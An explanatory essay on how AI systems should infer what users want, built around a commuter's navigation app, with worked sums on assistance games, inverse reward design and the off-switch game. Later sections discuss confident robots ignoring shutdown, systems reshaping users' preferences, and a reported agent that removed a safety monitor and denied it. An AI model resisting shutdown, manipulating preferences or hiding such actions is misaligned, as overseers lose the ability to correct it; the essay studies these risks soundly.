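The commuter gives up nothing by ticking a box, but each time she takes the calm route she gives up eight minutes, worth about $2.91 at the US rate. On eight mornings she turned that route down, so her setting may only describe the driver she would like to be. In the laboratory experiment on waiting, people similarly put a lower value on their time when the waits were hypothetical than when they were real.

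Her taps also reflect information the app doesn't have. She chose the setting once, but she picks each route knowing, for example, that a meeting starts at nine or that she overslept. An app that follows her choices also doesn't have to work out which of her wishes is the real one.

On this view, the app should list the fast route first. That is right only if her choices show what she prefers.

### Why choices can mislead

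The economist Amartya Sen questioned the assumption that choices reveal what people want in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both confess. If each acts as though she cared about the other, both keep quiet and do better even by selfish standards. An observer would conclude that they cared about each other, when they may just be following a useful rule against informing. Sen thought economists overestimated how hard it is to learn what people want by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to learn it from their behaviour.

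*Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. The commuter might be relieving a colleague who has worked all night. If she hurries because the thought of the tired colleague upsets her, she acts from sympathy, and hurrying makes her feel better. If being late wouldn't bother her but she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment, and she takes the fast road although she would find the calm one more pleasant. In either case she wants the fast road on workdays, but an app that concluded she enjoys driving fast would choose the wrong road for a Saturday visit to her sister.

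Sen also suggested that people rank their own sets of priorities. The commuter may choose by one set while wishing she had another, and she may be using the setting to express that wish.

Three of the five warning signs that Beshears and colleagues listed could apply to her. If the fast route was at the top of the screen when she started using the app, she may have been choosing passively. She may have little experience of the calm route. The benefit and harm of her choice could also come at different times, if she saves eight minutes now and gets a headache in the afternoon. The app's designers could check whether she is choosing passively by changing the order of the routes for a few weeks.

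Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled people with inconsistent preferences, where one part of a person acts on impulse and another makes plans. They considered a platform that tries only to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it. More use could mean that the content has become more valuable or just harder to resist, and the platform should respond in opposite ways to the two. A navigation app has the same difficulty if a bright "save 8 minutes" label makes more people tap the fast route.

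However, the preference a commuter states when planning isn't always the right one to act on. When she ticks "calm" in the evening, she isn't under pressure to get to work on time. An app that always followed that preference would treat every hurried choice as a weakness.

The app could avoid taking sides by aiming for her considered preference. It could suggest each route for a week and then ask which she would rather keep. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a related approach, in which a system tries to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works well when she has a fact wrong, such as when she thinks the calm route takes 20 minutes longer. It helps less when she knows all the facts and still wants different things in the evening and the morning.

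### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue, more radically, that preferences are the wrong thing for an AI system to aim at, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Someone who chooses the fast road today does so for a reason that may not apply tomorrow. The researchers propose that a system should instead meet standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help settle those standards.

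They argue that some training already works this way. Companies train language models partly on people's comparisons of replies, and usually describe this as learning human preferences. But the raters answer questions such as which reply follows the instructions better. Their answers are judgements of how good a reply is of its kind, and a rater can make them without wanting either reply.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a user wants or assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. It helps the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It respects the user's values, which can matter more than their immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may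 refuse to help the user harm them.

A human assistant who met this standard would probably offer the commuter the calm route, take the fast one when told to, and at some point mention the pattern. She would also refuse to speed past a school, however late the commuter was.

Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept an ordinary reward function for some narrow decisions, such as travel planning, where people are often willing to weigh time against comfort and a single score can represent what they want. Their objection is stronger if the app can also read the commuter's calendar and move her meetings. The app would then influence why she is in a hurry, and weights learned from her taps would be a poor guide to how she wants to organise her day.

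A defender of preferences can reply that the standard doesn't remove the problem, because an assistant that respects the commuter's values still has to work out whether her setting or her taps express them better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and treat this as separate from learning how to help. The standards may also favour the app's owner if the owner writes them, or suit the commuter badly if a majority does.

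A system can use both standards and evidence about what a person wants. Standards can settle what the system may do with someone's preferences and how it should treat a pedestrian, whose wishes never appear in a commuter's data. They give much less guidance on which of two lawful routes to put first, so the system still needs evidence about the commuter to make that choice.

### A machine that knows it doesn't know

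In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which starts out uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. "Preferences" here covers everything a person cares about, including other people, so Sen's commuter and her colleague fit this definition.

The mathematical version is called an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a human and a robot taking turns to act in a shared environment to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at first. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so independently in 2016.

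In an assistance game, the system learns while it helps instead of watching first and acting later, so it can ask, wait or begin with something easy to undo. The person can also act in order to teach. A commuter who knows that the app learns from her taps might choose the calm route on a day when she doesn't mind either way, just to teach it what she usually prefers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that what the system should learn from an action therefore depends on her whole way of choosing, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

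Stating a preference is also behaviour, so the app can weigh the commuter's setting against her taps. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that she wants speed or that she wants calm, and initially treats them as equally likely. It assumes that 90% of people who want calm would choose the calm setting, and so would 30% of people who want speed. Since she chose the calm setting, the app calculates that she is three times as likely to want calm as speed.

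The app also assumes that people who want speed tap the fast route 80% of the time, and people who want calm 20% of the time. Each fast tap multiplies the odds that she wants speed by four, and each calm tap divides them by four. After eight fast taps and two calm ones, the odds in favour of speed are

4⁸ / 4² / 3 ≈ 1,365 to 1.

Her taps far outweigh her setting because the app treats each one as independent evidence. But one cause, such as a school run that makes her late, could explain most of them. If the ten taps together are only as informative as a single fast tap, the odds are 4 to 3, or 57%. The same ten mornings can therefore leave the app almost certain or close to guessing, depending on what it assumes about how she chooses.

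### Treating a written goal as evidence

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to the goals they write. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so the reward is strong evidence of what she wants in those situations but weak evidence of what she wants in any others.

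Suppose a designer tests an app in a town where every road is paved and tells it to minimise travel time. Later the app runs in the countryside, where a gravel road takes 20 minutes, including 5 km of gravel, and a paved one takes 24. Taken literally, the written goal selects the gravel road. But the designer would have written the same goal whether drivers don't mind gravel or find each kilometre as bad as two extra minutes, because her town had none. If the app considers both equally likely, the gravel road counts as

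0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (20 + 5 × 2) = 25 minutes,

so the paved road is slightly better. If the designer had ignored traffic lights, by contrast, the app could infer that they don't matter much, because the town was full of them and she would have noticed bad routes.

In the original experiments, a simulated robot encountered lava that was not in the designer's test maps. The robot drove through the lava when it followed the written reward literally, but went around it when it treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and planned for the worse possibilities.

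New things are often harmless, so a robot cautious enough to avoid all of them won't be much use. The system also has to recognise that gravel is new and might matter, which it can't do if its map doesn't distinguish gravel from tarmac.

The commuter's setting is a written goal too. If she chose "calm" when the fast route ran through roadworks, that choice is weak evidence of what she wants now that the roadworks have gone.

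### How much is a question worth?

When the evidence is mixed, the app can ask. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 to someone who wants speed and −6 to someone who wants comfort, while a calm route is worth 4 to both. The app thinks there is a 60% chance that the commuter wants speed. A question costs 1, because it interrupts her. The expected values are

fast: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6
calm: 4
ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 6.6

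If the app doesn't ask her, its best choice is the calm route, even though she probably wants speed, because wrongly choosing the fast route would be so unpleasant for her. Asking is better than choosing either route without asking, as long as the burden of asking is below 3.6.

The benefit of asking depends on how uncertain the app's estimate is. With these numbers, the app should ask her when it estimates the chance that she wants speed at between about 17% and 90%. It should choose the calm route below that range and the fast route above it, without asking.

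Her answer may be unreliable, since her choices contradict one she has already given. Suppose her answer has the same probability r of being right whatever she wants. Following it is then worth 7.6r − 1, which is more than the calm route's 4 only if r is above about 66%. If r is 80%, asking is still worth 5.1.

Repeating "Do you prefer calm or fast?" would therefore add little. It would be more useful to ask whether she wants the fast route first on mornings when she leaves after eight. She can probably answer that more accurately, and the system could use her answer for months, so the question would take very little of her time per trip.

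The calculation depends on how much each route is worth to her, so a ranking isn't enough. The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues imply that her choices may not reveal the values 10, −6 and 4 if she is still learning which route suits her.

### Why an uncertain machine lets people stop it

A passenger also needs to be able to stop a car that is doing the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine would allow this. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

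A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. But if the robot is uncertain whether its plan is good for the human, and she stops it only when the plan is bad, her decision gives the robot useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person's decision is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad. They compare this with a standard result that someone who can use information freely never expects to be worse off for having it.

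This result holds only if the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning cut the power, the robot would learn nothing about what she wants, so it would have no reason to leave itself vulnerable to that kind of shutdown.

In this example, the commuter's car chooses between staying parked and taking the fast route, which is again worth 10 or −6. The last column assumes she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

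| Chance that she wants speed | Car goes without waiting | She decides and never errs | She decides and errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When she never errs, waiting is always better, but its advantage shrinks from 2.4 to 0.3 as the car's confidence rises. When she sometimes errs, the advantage disappears at about 84% confidence, and above that level, ignoring her would serve her better by the car's estimate.

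A self-driving car is sometimes right to ignore its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch. But a car with the wrong model of an adult passenger could treat her like the toddler.

The commuter's ten taps show how this could happen. The app that counted them separately reached odds of 1,365 to 1 that she wants speed. If she then pressed stop, and the app assumed she errs 10% of the time, the odds would fall only to about 152 to 1. The app would still put the probability that she wants the fast route above 99%, and would treat her objection as a mistake. If it was wrong about why she took the fast route, more of the same taps would still raise the odds.

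A system can also be too uncertain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that such a robot will keep waiting for permission and be too inefficient to be useful. For example, a self-driving car that needed its passenger to approve every turn would save the passenger little effort.

Other conditions can weaken the result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts from the original work that if a robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Garber and colleagues (2025) extended the game to robots and people who know different things. According to *The Oversight Game*, they showed that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a car that knows a bridge on the usual road has closed may have reason to ignore a passenger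 who tells it to go back to that road.

### Can the proposal be repaired?

Supporters of Russell's approach can reply that fading deference does no harm if the machine is confident and right, since there is little left to correct. According to *The Veto Variable*, a 2017 paper by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. This is reassuring only if the robot has a good model of those people, which the commuter's app lacked.

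It would help if the app's model included explanations other than a taste for speed, such as lateness or a misleading screen, and allowed for causes its designers left out. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an assistant should also remain uncertain about a person's condition and how she understands the situation, and should preserve ways for her to redirect or stop it. But designers can't list every explanation in advance, so a broader model makes overconfidence less likely without ruling it out.

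Another option is to make the decision to stop independent of the machine's estimate of her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which every action includes a separate choice about whether to shut down. It requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other. In the commuter's car, confidence about routes would then not be a reason to keep driving. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use limited human oversight and doesn't try to learn people's preferences.

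For safety-critical controls, a fixed rule seems better than a calculation. The people responsible for a car can decide in advance that any adult passenger may stop it where it is safe, and that a toddler may not. The car then doesn't have to estimate whether a passenger is rational enough to be allowed to stop it.

### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on small problems, because a robot has to plan while considering every goal the person might have. *The Oversight Game* calls AssistanceZero, presented by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025, the first scalable approach. Their assistant helped build structures in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person had in mind. It learned to predict both what the person would do next and what she was trying to build. In a study with human players, it reduced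 the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

This is good evidence that a machine can help while still uncertain about the goal, even when there are too many possible goals to list. But a player building a house usually knows which house she wants, and a misplaced block does little harm and is easy to remove. The commuter may not know what she wants, and neither she nor the app can undo a late arrival.

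*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes the theory more flexible by letting the person's preferences differ from one round to the next, as the commuter's might between Monday and Friday. It measures success by how well the person and the assistant do together. However, it assumes that all the preferences are fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot change what the person wants, although real assistants can.

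### Systems that change what people want

A system that changes people's preferences can improve its score without serving them better. Suppose a month of calm routes is worth 6 to the commuter and a month of fast ones 2. If she drives only fast routes for a month, she becomes impatient, and from then on a fast month is worth 9 to her and a calm one 1. Over a year, the totals would be

calm all year: 12 × 6 = 72
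fast all year: 2 + 11 × 9 = 101

A system that maximised the satisfaction she reports at the time would choose the fast routes and make her impatient. By her original preferences, the year of fast routes is worth only 12 × 2 = 24. The system could make her impatient without anyone intending it, provided it can plan far enough ahead and predict how she will change.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that common training methods can reward systems for influencing the preferences they are supposed to serve. They then compared eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious.

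Using the commuter's original preferences, for example, would stop the app from making her impatient. It would also discourage the app from showing her a riverside route that she doesn't want to try but would come to love. Using her later preferences could justify making her impatient, since she might be glad afterwards that she changed. Averaging the two requires someone to decide how much each counts.

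Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which preferences change, including learning, reflection, deliberate effort and adapting to whatever is available. Most people would see nothing wrong with a commuter changing her preference after learning that the calm route is only eight minutes slower, but they might object if she got used to stress because the app never offered anything else. The researchers agree with Carroll's group that nobody has found an obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence.

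They also describe a risk for systems that adjust their goal to each instruction. If the system adds up its reward across many instructions, its total is higher when people ask for things that are easy to deliver. It might therefore persuade the commuter to ask for the fast route because fast routes are easier to find.

A system that never updates avoids some of this, but its data goes out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the usual methods for training language models fix the preference data when people provide it, so the finished model doesn't reflect later changes in its users or the world. Data from the commuter's first week wouldn't account for her new job. If the app keeps learning, its designers could sometimes vary which route it lists first and check whether her stated wishes change with the order. That would show whether the app is influencing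 her, but not whether the influence leaves her worse off.

### Instructions and values in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies that run AI assistants already need a policy for such conflicts. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them.

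*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. A user's considered preferences therefore matter, but she has to form them herself.

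Under the Spec, preferences that a model infers from context must also never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A single request doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

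Under these rules, a navigation assistant would probably keep listing the calm route first, because the commuter chose that setting explicitly and the assistant has only inferred that she prefers speed. It would take the fast route whenever she tapped it, without changing the setting. It could also tell her that she often picks the fast route and offer to list it first. If she does prefer speed, she has to make an extra tap most mornings until she accepts the offer. But she can predict what the assistant will do and change it, which would be harder if it relied on an inference she couldn't see.

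The rules also differ from Russell's proposal in how they handle oversight. According to Mowshowitz, under the Spec models should support correction and shutdown, and this does not depend on how uncertain they are about what people want. This avoids the problem of models deferring less as they become more confident, provided that training instils the rule.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the Spec's values conflict. A commuter who asks for calm but keeps choosing speed is a mild case of such a conflict, while a patient who asks for no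 more treatment but keeps coming to her appointments would be a much harder one.
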